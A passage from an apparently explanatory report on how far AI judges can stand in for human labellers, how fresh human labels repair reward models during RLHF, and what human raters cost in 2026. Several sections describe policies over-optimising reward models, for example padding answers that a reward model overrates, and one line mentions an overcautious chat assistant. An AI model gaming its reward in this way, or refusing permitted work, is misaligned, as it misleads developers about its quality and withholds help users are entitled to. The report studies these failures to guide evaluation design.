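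For example, suppose 10 of every 100 answers are bad and the judge is right 90% of the time. The judge then makes ten mistakes per 100 answers, as many as there are bad answers. At best, it flags all ten bad answers and ten good ones, so half its flags are false alarms. The squared correlation is then 0.44, and each human label is as useful as 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge instead misses five bad answers and wrongly flags five good ones, each label is as useful as only 1.25. In the best case, the multiplier is 2 × (1 − f), where f is the share of bad answers, so it approaches two as bad answers become rare but never reaches it.

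The limit matters most for new models, which are often at least as good as any available judge. It also matters when a model grades its own answers, as DeepSeek-V4 did in training, unless grading is easier than answering.

A judge's high agreement with people doesn't remove the limit. If 90% of answers are good and a judge passes 90% of all answers at random, it agrees with people 82% of the time, although its verdicts contain no information about which answers are good. Dorner and colleagues show that agreement alone is also a poor basis for ranking models. A judge with 85% agreement could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, reversing a true difference of almost 30.

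In the paper's experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. The theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it is judging, so the same limit applies when newer judges evaluate newer models.

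### Cases outside the limit

The clearest exception is a task where judging is much easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises to 2 ÷ ε. With a judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes, each human label could therefore be as informative as up to eight labels used without the judge. A specialised judge with plenty of training data might be this accurate, as might a strong model judging a much weaker one.

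Letting the judge express uncertainty helps a little. When Llama-3.1-405B gave probabilities instead of firm verdicts on MMLU, its scores saved more labels. They cut the number needed by slightly more than half for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge, but by less than half for models about as strong as the judge or stronger. Dividing the answers into groups before sampling can also help, but in the researchers' tests with leading models, adding a judge to this rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

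Another option is to accept an estimate that is slightly wrong on average but varies less. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, and confines each error rate to a plausible range. If people label 20 bad answers and the judge catches 14, for example, the method allows only catch rates between about 57% and 79%. This stops a few odd labels from pushing the estimate to an implausible value. But it introduces bias when the true error rate lies outside the range, and the researchers chose ranges with only a 75% probability of containing it.

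The basic method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't divide the answers into groups. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were few. If the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels, so matching the best alternative's accuracy would still take about 70% as many human labels.

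### Setting the number of reviews in advance

Developers often check an AI judge against people once and then, if agreement looks high enough, rely on the judge alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a two-stage design that keeps human labels in the final estimate. The judge scores all N items, and people review a random n of them. The developer first decides how many reviews a purely human study would need, n*, and then chooses n and N so that

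1 ÷ n* = R² ÷ N + (1 − R²) ÷ n

R² is the share of the variation in human scores that the judge's scores explain. Suppose a study using only human reviews would need n* = 200 of them, and R² is 0.7. If the judge scores 2,000 items, 65 human reviews are enough. If it scores only 400, the study needs 93. Even with unlimited judge scores, the number of human reviews can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 in this example.

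An R² of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84, which is a demanding standard. At a correlation of 0.7, R² is only 0.49, and the same study with 2,000 judge scores would need 108 human reviews.

The design relies on an estimate of R² from a pilot study, and overestimating R² makes the measurement less precise than planned. If a developer plans for 0.7 and the true figure is 0.5, the 65 reviews give the precision of about 126 reviews instead of 200. The measurement is still right on average.

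People should review more of the kinds of item that the judge predicts less reliably. Kim considers 1,000 items in two equal groups, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The best plan for matching 200 human reviews uses 94, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take 102, and a plan with 150 reviews from the first group, which the judge already predicts well, would take 195. Across Kim's examples, the best split saved at most 12.9% compared with equal rates.

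### What 32 judges are worth

A developer might hope to replace human labels by asking many AI judges and averaging their answers. Averaging works well when the judges make different mistakes. If they share mistakes, k judges are worth only

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones, where r is the average correlation between their errors. With r at 0.4, 32 judges are worth 2.4 independent judges, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.5.

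*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared 32 models with people on questions that people often disagree about, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The models labeled 1,000 questions in each of three sets, and each question also had labels from 100 people. The split among the models estimated the split among the people about as accurately as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people per question would have in the three sets. When the researchers counted only whether each model's label was right or wrong, the 32 models were equivalent to about two independent votes.

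Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help. Li and colleagues project that an unlimited number would be worth 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people on the three sets, so asking five people per question would be more accurate than using any number of such models. On a separate set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 models was worth only 1.5 people.

Choosing judges carefully improves a panel more than adding judges does. In panels of five or seven, the researchers replaced one or two of the most accurate models with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best replacements raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made its errors more varied, because the strongest models had tended to make the same mistakes. The researchers chose and scored the panels on the same questions, so the gains could be smaller on new ones.

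### A bias that more comparisons can't reveal

Some developers try to remove a judge's bias without any human labels. They add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula, fit it to the judge's comparisons, and subtract the estimated effect of length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the bias can't be estimated from these comparisons alone. Suppose a judge always behaves as if long answers were 1 point better than short ones. The long answers might really be 1 point better, or they might be equally good and the judge biased towards length by 1 point. Both explanations predict the same result for every comparison, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. In 48 sets of real judgments, every split between quality and bias fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

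The fitted model still produces a result because the standard method assumes that quality and length are unrelated. The adjustment works when that assumption is true. In one test, Xu and colleagues wrote answers whose length was unrelated to their quality, and the adjustment raised the share of the five best answers that Llama-3.1-8B identified from 50% to 82%. On a set of news summaries where people preferred longer ones, a similar adjustment reduced the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%.

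A bias towards whichever answer comes first is easier to measure, because the developer can show the judge the same pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues similarly measure length bias by having the judge compare a short and a long version of the same content. Any preference between the two measures the bias directly, assuming the extra words add nothing people value. Human judges would have to check that assumption.

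The alternative is to collect a few trusted comparisons and apply the length adjustment only if the adjusted scores agree with them at least as well as the raw scores do. With ten or more trusted comparisons per set, this rule never allowed a harmful adjustment in 6,000 trials at each number of comparisons tested. But ten were often too few to show that an adjustment would help. The rule allowed useful adjustments in 34% of trials with ten comparisons and 59% with forty.

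### Choosing cases by uncertainty

Labelling answers at random seems wasteful if some judge scores are more reliable than others. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposes making an answer more likely to be labelled when the predictor is less certain about it, and using inverse-propensity weighting to keep the estimate unbiased. Ideally, the probability is proportional to the typical size of the predictor's error on that kind of answer.

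Suppose a judge's typical error is 1 point on half of the answers and 3 points on the other half. If people label the error-prone half three times as often, 500 labels give as precise an estimate as 625 spread evenly. But if the judge's confidence is misleading and people label the reliable half three times as often, 500 labels are only as good as about 270 spread evenly. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) found this kind of loss in practice when uncertainty scores were poor, because a few labels received huge weights. It recommends a compromise between uncertainty-based and even sampling, depending on how good the scores are.

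Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran the original method on a post-election survey, varying how much the sampling depended on uncertainty. Ignoring uncertainty altogether gave slightly narrower margins of error than the original half-and-half mixture. They then proved a result about rules that set the labelling rate before looking at the current item. Each item adds to the variance in proportion to

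(predictor's error)² ÷ (probability of labelling)

A rule with no information about the item can reduce this only by raising the probability, so a good learning algorithm soon settles at the highest constant rate the budget allows.

The theorem doesn't cover rules that depend on the current item, as the original method's does. Li, who proposed the anchor monitor described earlier, therefore overstates it in calling it a proof that uncertainty-driven sampling is asymptotically no better than a fixed budget. Sfyraki and Wang tested those rules in experiments instead. On three real datasets and one artificial one, a nearly constant rate gave margins about as narrow as the uncertainty-driven method did. Both did better than a constant rate with a predictor that never changed, which suggests that the gain came from retraining the predictor on the new labels, not from choosing which items to label.

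A random sample is therefore a sensible default for estimating an average, unless the developer has evidence that the judge's confidence predicts its errors. But an average can miss a decline in one topic. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them, even when the stronger AI judge scored 30% of outputs, while separate monitors for each topic did. Separate estimates require more human labels. If 200 labels give a margin of about 5 points for one pass rate, the same precision on each of 20 topics takes about 4,000.

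## How fresh human labels are fed back into training

A few hundred fresh labels can show a developer that a reward model has become inaccurate. To repair it, the developer has to collect human judgments of the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model on them. In the earlier example of length and quality, comparisons that include the policy's new 500-word answers would teach the reward model to stop rewarding padding. The policy would then improve until it began producing more of something else that the reward model overrates, so developers usually have to repeat the repair.

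### Four schedules

Developers can fit labels into training in four ways.

- Label once: people compare pairs of the starting policy's answers, and the developer uses the resulting reward model for the whole run.
- Label in rounds: after training the policy, the developer has it write new pairs, collects labels on them, fits a new reward model and trains the policy again. The cycle repeats a set number of times.
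- Update continuously: the policy writes a small batch of pairs and people label them. The reward model and the policy each take a small training step, and the next batch follows.
- Stop when the true score falls: the policy trains for a fixed number of steps, and people then score a small sample of its outputs. If the average has not fallen, training continues. If it has, the developer collects more labels and updates the reward model before going on.

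| Schedule | Labels | Computation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label once | One batch, which goes stale | Lowest | One wait, before training |
| Label in rounds | A new batch every round | Both models train again every round | One wait per round |
| Update continuously | A few at every step | One run with many small updates | A wait at every step, unless training runs ahead of the labels |
| Stop when the true score falls | Regular checks, plus a new batch after each fall | One run, plus reward-model updates | A wait at every check and update |

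*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compares the first three schedules. Its version of rounds collects 400 batches of 64 choices at a time, then restarts both models and trains them on every batch so far. Over eight rounds, the models train on 400 + 800 + … + 3,200 = 14,400 batches, although there are only 3,200 batches of labels. Sixteen rounds half as long would use the same number of labels but take 27,200 batches of training. Shorter rounds keep the labels fresher, but they soon require an impractical amount of computation.

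Frequently retraining the reward model can also make the policy worse. Ackermann and colleagues refitted their reward model to reweighted old labels, and got better results when they did this every 100,000 training samples than when they did it more often. They suspect that the part of the training algorithm that predicts future scores needs time to adjust to each new reward model.

Continuous updating avoids the repeated training, but people have to answer before every step. With batches of 64, 20,000 labels take about 313 batches. If people needed an hour for each batch, training would wait 13 days in total. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues avoided the wait by running the agent's training, the human comparisons and the reward model's training at the same time. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short clips, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of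 their time. People take far longer to compare two research reports, so a policy that didn't wait would change more before their labels arrived.

### Four rounds of labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested labelling in rounds. A policy with 410 million parameters answered instructions from AlpacaFarm, a collection of chat tasks. In each of four rounds, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of people, chose the better answer in pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. Much smaller reward models learned from these choices, and the policy trained against them for 6,000 steps. Nearly every set-up ran eight times with different random seeds.

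The researchers compared three ways to combine old and new labels: training the new reward model on the latest round alone, on all rounds together, or on a sample from all rounds the size of one round. All three did much better than labelling once. After a single round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, at a KL divergence of about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at that distance with all three methods.

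Keeping all the labels gave the highest gold scores, with the clearest lead at divergences between 50 and 200. It requires no extra labels, because the other two methods collect just as many and then leave some out. It only adds time to train the reward model, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The advantage may come mainly from having more labels. By the fourth round, the reward model that kept everything had four times as many labels as each of the other two. When the number of labels was equal, a mixture of old and new ones did only slightly better than new ones alone. The gold model also used the same standard in every round, so its old labels never became wrong, whereas people's labels can when their standards change.

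The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Wolf and colleagues compared the distributions of the two models' scores and found that the new reward model matched the gold model well on answers like those in its latest labels. The gap widened again as the policy's answers became less like the labelled ones. Each round therefore let the policy improve further before the reward model failed, but the reward model still failed eventually.

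In the comparison above, each round started from the original policy. Continuing from the previous round's policy would save computation, but it also preserves whatever that policy learned by exploiting the old reward model. When the researchers tried this, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the answers after long training. Starting from a blend of the policy's weights before and after the previous round worked better but did not rescue the runs that had over-optimised most, so a developer may need to replace the policy even after fresh labels have corrected the reward model.

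### Training until the expert's score falls

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, considered work that only a few experts can judge well. In one of their two tasks, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned a first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output and scored it out of 100. During training, the smaller model in each task also graded that task's outputs in place of the expert.

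To set a ceiling, the researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 expert grades and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured every cheaper method by

share of the gap recovered = (final score − starting score) ÷ (ceiling − starting score)

A method that recovers 35% of the gap for stories therefore raises the score by about 14 points.

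Their first method changes only the grader's instructions:

1. The policy writes new outputs, and the expert grades and comments on a sample of them.
2. A strong language model turns ten of these examples into a rubric for the grader. It repeats this to produce 20 candidate rubrics for stories, or ten for plans.
3. The researchers keep the three rubrics that agree best with the expert on a separate set of outputs, 800 for stories or 960 for plans.
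4. The policy trains for 50 steps against the combined scores from these rubrics.
5. The expert grades about 100 of the policy's latest outputs. If the average score has fallen by a standard deviation or more, the process returns to step 1. Otherwise it returns to step 4.

The second method fine-tunes the grader on the expert's critiques and scores. It updates the grader at fixed intervals, without waiting for the expert's score to fall.

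| Task | How the grader learned | Share of the gap recovered | Expert samples, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Rubrics | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, smaller budgets | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, largest budget | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Plans | Rubrics | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
| Plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times fewer |

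A grader that followed the expert's original instructions, with no updates, recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans. Rubrics were much better than this simpler baseline for stories, but no better for plans.

The rubric method used most of its expert grades to detect over-optimisation and choose between rubrics. The run on stories used about 3,000 grades, but each rubric drew on only ten examples. Ye and Benton don't give separate totals for the two uses, but at their setting of 100 grades every 50 steps, 1,000 steps of training would use 2,000 grades on checks for over-optimisation alone. The process can reuse those grades later to compare rubrics, which reduces the number of new grades it needs.

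They accepted this expense because over-optimisation was difficult to reverse. After a policy had trained for 350 steps against the first grader, new rubrics based on fresh comments generally matched the expert less closely than the first rubrics had at the start. Later rounds of rubric writing added little to the score.

A cheaper forecast did not remove the need for checks. For a small training step, the expected change in the expert's score is roughly

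step size × average of (expert score × grader's advantage)

Suppose the grader gives four answers advantages of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, and the expert scores them 60, 70, 70 and 50. The average product of advantage and score is 3.5, which predicts that the expert's score will rise, even though the grader rated the first answer above the two that the expert scored highest. In practice, such forecasts usually predicted a rise even while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that this is partly because scores can collapse suddenly when a policy starts to write incoherent or very long outputs. It also took about 1,000 expert grades to measure precisely how well the grader and expert agreed.

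Fine-tuning gave much better results but needed more labels at the beginning. The smallest budget for stories started with 3,000 graded examples and added 1,500 at each update, because training on only a few examples reduced the grader's agreement with the expert. Because the two methods differ both in how the grader learns and in when it is updated, the experiments can't show whether waiting for a fall in the true score works better than updating at regular intervals.

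The expert's comments were more valuable than the scores. A grader that learned only from scores allowed over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update, even with as many examples as the largest fine-tuning budget. A grader that learned only from comments did as well as one that received both. Experts who find it hard to score a story could therefore just explain what is wrong with it.

In another test, the researchers retrained the story policy from scratch against graders from different stages. Training against the second or third grader recovered the whole gap, but training against the first, which had learned only from the starting policy's stories, did not. All three graders matched the expert's judgments about equally well near the start, but the later two remained more accurate after several hundred steps. This supports collecting labels as the policy changes, although the later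 graders had also seen more examples. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

The DeepMind study reports a larger saving from continuous updating. Asghari and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts about writing, coding, science and other topics. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices supplied the labels. The researchers measured each policy by its win rate, which is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the same reward model would prefer its answer to the starting policy's.

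With continuous updating and carefully chosen comparisons, fewer than 20,000 labels produced the same win rate as 200,000 labels collected once. The researchers used the older method's best saved version, so over-optimisation did not put it at a disadvantage.

Earlier continuous methods tended to collapse after some number of batches. Standard training raises or lowers an answer's probability using a signal equal to its predicted chance of winning a comparison, minus one half. If the reward model gives one answer a 60% chance of beating another, their signals are +0.10 and −0.10. The researchers add a small positive amount to both signals. Adding 0.01, for example, makes them +0.11 and −0.09. This prevented the collapse without slowing learning.

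The policy generates 16 answers to a prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 extra output layers, which start with different random weights and each predict which answer in a pair will win. The system requests a label for the pair on which these predictions vary most.

The variance of the predictions separates a close call from a lack of knowledge. Suppose all 100 predictions for a pair are 50%. The variance is zero, and a label would give the reward model little information. If half the predictions are 90% and half are 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would give evidence about which half is right. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair in the study was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

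The study's abstract also projects that a million labels would match a billion collected once, a 1,000-fold saving. No experiment came near that size. The researchers had 200,000 training prompts, and they extended the results by fitting each method's win rate to

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n ÷ a)^−b

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants for each method. The projection therefore extends the older method's curve to 5,000 times as many labels as its largest run.

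The tenfold saving at 20,000 labels is an experimental result, but the 1,000-fold saving at a million is a forecast that depends on both curves keeping their shape. Small errors in the curves would change the forecast greatly. When the new method goes from 20,000 labels to a million, a 50-fold increase, the number the old method needs to match it rises 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion. That requires the new method's b to be about 2.2 times the old one's. If the ratio were 1.8, a million labels would match about 230 million, a 230-fold saving.

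### When choosing informative cases helps

Ye and Benton also compared random examples with two sets chosen because they looked informative: outputs whose scores varied most when the same grader assessed them ten times, and outputs on which the grader and the expert disagreed most. Neither set produced rubrics that agreed better with the expert than rubrics based on random examples did.

The results probably differ partly because the studies measured uncertainty differently. Repeated scores from one grader show how inconsistent it is, but a grader that makes the same mistake ten times will appear certain. The DeepMind system compares 100 predictors that can learn different things from the same labels, so it is more likely to find gaps in what they have learned. Choosing candidates on which the grader and the expert disagree finds the grader's mistakes, but it saves no expert time because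 the expert has to grade every candidate first.

The selected cases also had much less influence in Ye and Benton's experiment. They wrote each rubric from only five to ten examples, chosen from a pool of about 100, and two rubrics based on the same examples differed more in quality than the selection methods did on average. In the DeepMind study, selection affected every label throughout training. The kind of feedback may matter too, because a choice between two nearly identical answers contains almost no information, while a detailed critique of almost any story can give the grader useful information. Neither study used the other's method, so these explanations are untested.

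Selecting which pairs of answers to label may not help, even when the labels are used to train a model's weights. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection with an online form of direct preference optimisation, in which models labelled answers from the current policy. With policies of up to 7 billion parameters, selection gave little or no consistent gain over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The paper suggests that answers from the current policy are already informative enough for random selection to work well.

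Their rule chose prompts for which the policy's answers were least predictable, then chose the pairs with the widest gap between the policy's implied scores. A wide gap means the policy already strongly favours one answer, whereas DeepMind's rule selects pairs whose winner is in doubt. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection method, so their result doesn't contradict DeepMind's finding.

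Non-random selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness with a safety-specific judge, some runs with random selection collapsed, which lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points. With non-random selection, training was more stable and accuracy hardly changed, but win rate did not improve meaningfully.

Choosing pairs by disagreement among predictors doesn't always help either. Christiano and colleagues used a simpler version in 2017, selecting pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed, and found that it made performance worse in some tasks. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows mathematically how a method that seeks out uncertainty can collect the wrong comparisons. Suppose there are three possible answers, one good and two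 bad, and it is uncertain how each bad answer compares with the good one. The method then generates more of the bad answers. If people are asked to compare the two bad answers with each other, their labels provide no information about the good one.

In Li and Yan's example, the method has at least a 16% chance of remaining stuck for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with

largest possible reward ÷ strength of the KL penalty

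If this ratio is 10, the method can stay stuck for about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that each label gives evidence about whether the latest change was an improvement. They prove that the average shortfall then shrinks over time in a simplified setting with a fixed list of answers and no prompts. They give no results for language models.

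Random pairs from the current policy are a reasonable starting point for training. A developer with a good measure of the reward model's epistemic uncertainty may save many labels by using it to choose pairs, but those pairs can't serve as an audit sample.

### Updating a grader on a human-labelled portion

Some labels can stay useful throughout training if they describe something that doesn't change. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained AI judges that compare two answers, write a critique and name the better one. Such a judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason, since it has only two options. In tests of several existing judges, typically 20% to 30% of the correct choices came with flawed critiques.

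To reward the judge for good reasons as well as correct choices, the researchers compared its critiques with critiques that people had written of the same answers. Only part of the training data included human critiques, so they trained a second model to predict how well the judge's critique would match a human one. At every training step, they updated this second model on the data with human critiques, then used it to score the judge's critiques on the rest.

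The updates kept the second model accurate as the judge's writing changed. A version that learned from the human critiques only at the beginning started out about as accurate but gradually got worse. On the dataset that supplied the human critiques, training with the updated version worked about as well as using human critiques for every example. The whole method added 26% to the time per training step for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% for one with 32 billion.

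People wrote all the critiques before training began, so the method reused old human labels and collected no new ones. This worked because the answers being compared stayed the same. If a person pointed out that an answer gives the wrong date, that remains true however the judge's critiques change. In ordinary RLHF, the policy keeps writing new answers, and an old critique may not apply to them. Wang and colleagues also used another AI model to measure how closely two critiques matched, so that model's mistakes could affect training.

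### Models in place of human labellers

The experiments by Wolf and colleagues, Ye and Benton, and Asghari and colleagues all use AI models in place of human labellers. This let the researchers run many comparisons that would have been too expensive with people. But in each study, the model that supplied the labels also judged the final policy, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's biases would appear to have improved.

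The simulated choices may also be unusually easy to learn from. The DeepMind labeller generates them with the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward model uses the same formula to learn from them. With real raters, some of the variation among the 100 predictors might reflect disagreements between people, which more labels would not settle. Ye and Benton's expert varies by four or five points when it grades the same story again, but its scores aren't affected by fatigue or by differences in taste between raters.

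None of the three studies tests how waiting for human labels would affect training. If an expert needed 15 minutes to read and criticise a story, the 1,500 examples for one of Ye and Benton's smallest updates would take 375 hours. Ten experts would need about a week, and in the meantime training would have to pause or continue with an outdated grader. The studies also don't show what happens when a policy becomes good enough to mislead the people who judge it. Ye and Benton deliberately used an expert much stronger than the policy. With a weaker expert, new labels could reward the mistakes they are supposed to correct.

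There is some evidence from real people that fresh labels help. In 2022, the developers of the overcautious chat assistant described earlier tested labelling in rounds with paid crowdworkers. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. They trained another on the same number, split equally among early models' answers, answers chosen by best-of-n selection, and answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Because the totals were equal, the improvement came from which answers people had judged, not from more labels. The test covered only helpfulness and did not measure how many labels a developer could save.

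## What it costs to keep people judging

Every method of checking or repairing a predictor needs people available to judge. A developer has to find them, teach them the guidelines, keep their standards consistent and give them enough work that they stay. Most of that expense remains when predictions replace the bulk of human judgments, so each remaining human label costs more.

### A weekly budget

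Suppose a developer has people label 300 outputs a week, about as many as Netflix does. Three raters judge each output and spend five minutes on it, so the work takes

300 × 3 × 5 minutes = 4,500 minutes = 75 hours

At $50 an hour, the 900 labels cost $3,750 in pay, or $4.17 each. That is the price of one more label. Other costs hardly depend on the number of labels. For a pool of 15 raters, the weekly bill might include:

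- $750 for an hour of calibration each, in which raters discuss hard cases and agree how the guidelines apply
- $500 to train one replacement for ten hours
- $3,000 for a full-time lead at $75 an hour, who recruits, schedules and revises the guidelines
- $250 for an experienced rater to spend five hours checking other people's labels

These invented but plausible figures add up to $4,500 a week, which gives

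cost per label = $4.17 + $4,500 ÷ number of labels

| Outputs a week | Labels | Hours of rating | Pay for rating | Total with standing costs | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 | $12,500 | $17,000 | $5.67 |
| 300 | 900 | 75 | $3,750 | $8,250 | $9.17 |
| 100 | 300 | 25 | $1,250 | $5,750 | $19.17 |
| 30 | 90 | 7.5 | $375 | $4,875 | $54.17 |

A developer who cuts the work from 300 outputs to 30 buys 90% fewer labels but saves only 41% of the money. The remaining labels average $54 each, but that figure is a poor guide to whether more labels are worth buying because it includes the fixed cost of the pool. While the pool exists, another label still costs $4.17, and going back from 30 outputs to 100 would add only $875 a week. The average can nevertheless make the remaining labels look like an obvious thing to cut next, especially beside AI feedback at less than a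 cent.

Disbanding the pool between studies should save money, since training 15 new raters for ten hours each costs $7,500, less than two weeks of standing costs. But the developer then has to wait for recruiting and training, and loses some ability to compare results over time. If the raters hired in June are stricter than January's, opinion may have changed, or the new raters may be harder to please. Keeping even a few of the January raters would help distinguish between these explanations.

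Human judging also causes delays. If each rater works five hours a week, the whole pool needs a week to judge 300 outputs. Doubling the pool halves the wait but doubles the cost of calibrating raters.

### What raters earn in late 2026

The median advertised rate on AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* was $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms, with a typical range of $35 to $150. The site is a job board that earns referral fees, so it benefits from making the work look attractive, but individual listings show similar figures. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of AI training data, offers $50 to $60 an hour in *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. In a listing on AITraining.jobs, another supplier, micro1, offers $40 to $70 an hour for evaluating prompts and responses. For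 specialists, bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more.

Pay varies widely for nominally the same expertise. In law, medicine and finance, *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs lists $24 an hour at Volga Partners and $300 at Surge AI for roles open to US residents. A label that takes five minutes would cost $2 at the lower rate and $25 at the higher.

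Many raters earn much less than the advertised median. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. The workers reported a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Both organisations campaign on behalf of workers and the sample is small, so the percentages may not hold for the whole workforce. Still, the gap between $15 and $50 shows that human judgment has more than one market.

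A developer who hires raters through a supplier pays more than the raters receive. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a summary by the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi (2026) of financial documents obtained by The Information. At that ratio, $50 of pay costs the customer about $75, and the 75 hours in the budget cost $5,625. This is less than the $8,250 it costs a developer to run a pool directly, because a supplier can spread its recruiting over many customers. The customer still has to decide what counts as a good answer and revise the guidelines when that changes. Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. If contractors' pay remained nearly all of its direct cost, $50 of pay would then cost a customer about $114.

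### From rating answers to writing rubrics

Spending on human expertise is growing quickly. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind products such as chatbots. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's revenue reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. It plans to open an office in Asia, partly to sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

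In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), describes a network of more than five million experts and argues that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models improve. The active workforce is far smaller. Earlier in the year, Mercor said that about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week, as Josh Dzieza (2026) reported in *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine.

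Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. Some still judge chatbot answers, but many now write rubrics, ideal answers, or step-by-step accounts of how they reached those answers. Others invent requests that current models can't handle. Teams of professionals also spend days playing the staff of a fictional company, producing the emails, meeting minutes and forecasts that an AI agent will later work with.

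Much of a rubric's appeal is its low cost. A rubric that takes an expert three hours to write at $50 an hour costs $150, and an AI judge can then apply it to every answer the policy writes to that prompt. Over 500 answers, that is 30 cents of expert time per answer, compared with $4.17 for a person to read each one. The saving depends on the rubric staying accurate as the answers change, but the rubric can stay in use without an expert looking at those answers.

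Huang and Wang (2026) describe the same shift in China in *AI 数据公司凶猛* ("The Fierce AI Data Companies"), an article for the technology outlet Guixingren Pro. They say demand is moving from labels to tasks, simulated environments and verifiers, which are programs or rules that check an answer. They report prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a single record of a user's behaviour in an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of office work. These records show what people did, and producing them doesn't require anyone to judge a model's output.

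Buyers have also become more demanding. Huang and Wang describe model developers testing whether purchased data improves a model, and blacklisting suppliers whose data is a mess. Verifiers need the same scrutiny as labels. OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and a check of 138 of its tasks found material problems in 59.4%. OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so the share across the whole benchmark is probably lower. But people had already screened those tasks, which suggests that human-written checks need maintenance.

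The market for human expertise is growing and changing. Revenue figures don't show whether people judge more model outputs than they used to, because suppliers don't publish how much of their income comes from ratings. A developer could spend more on experts every year and still have fewer people reading outputs from the model it is training.

### Projects that end without notice

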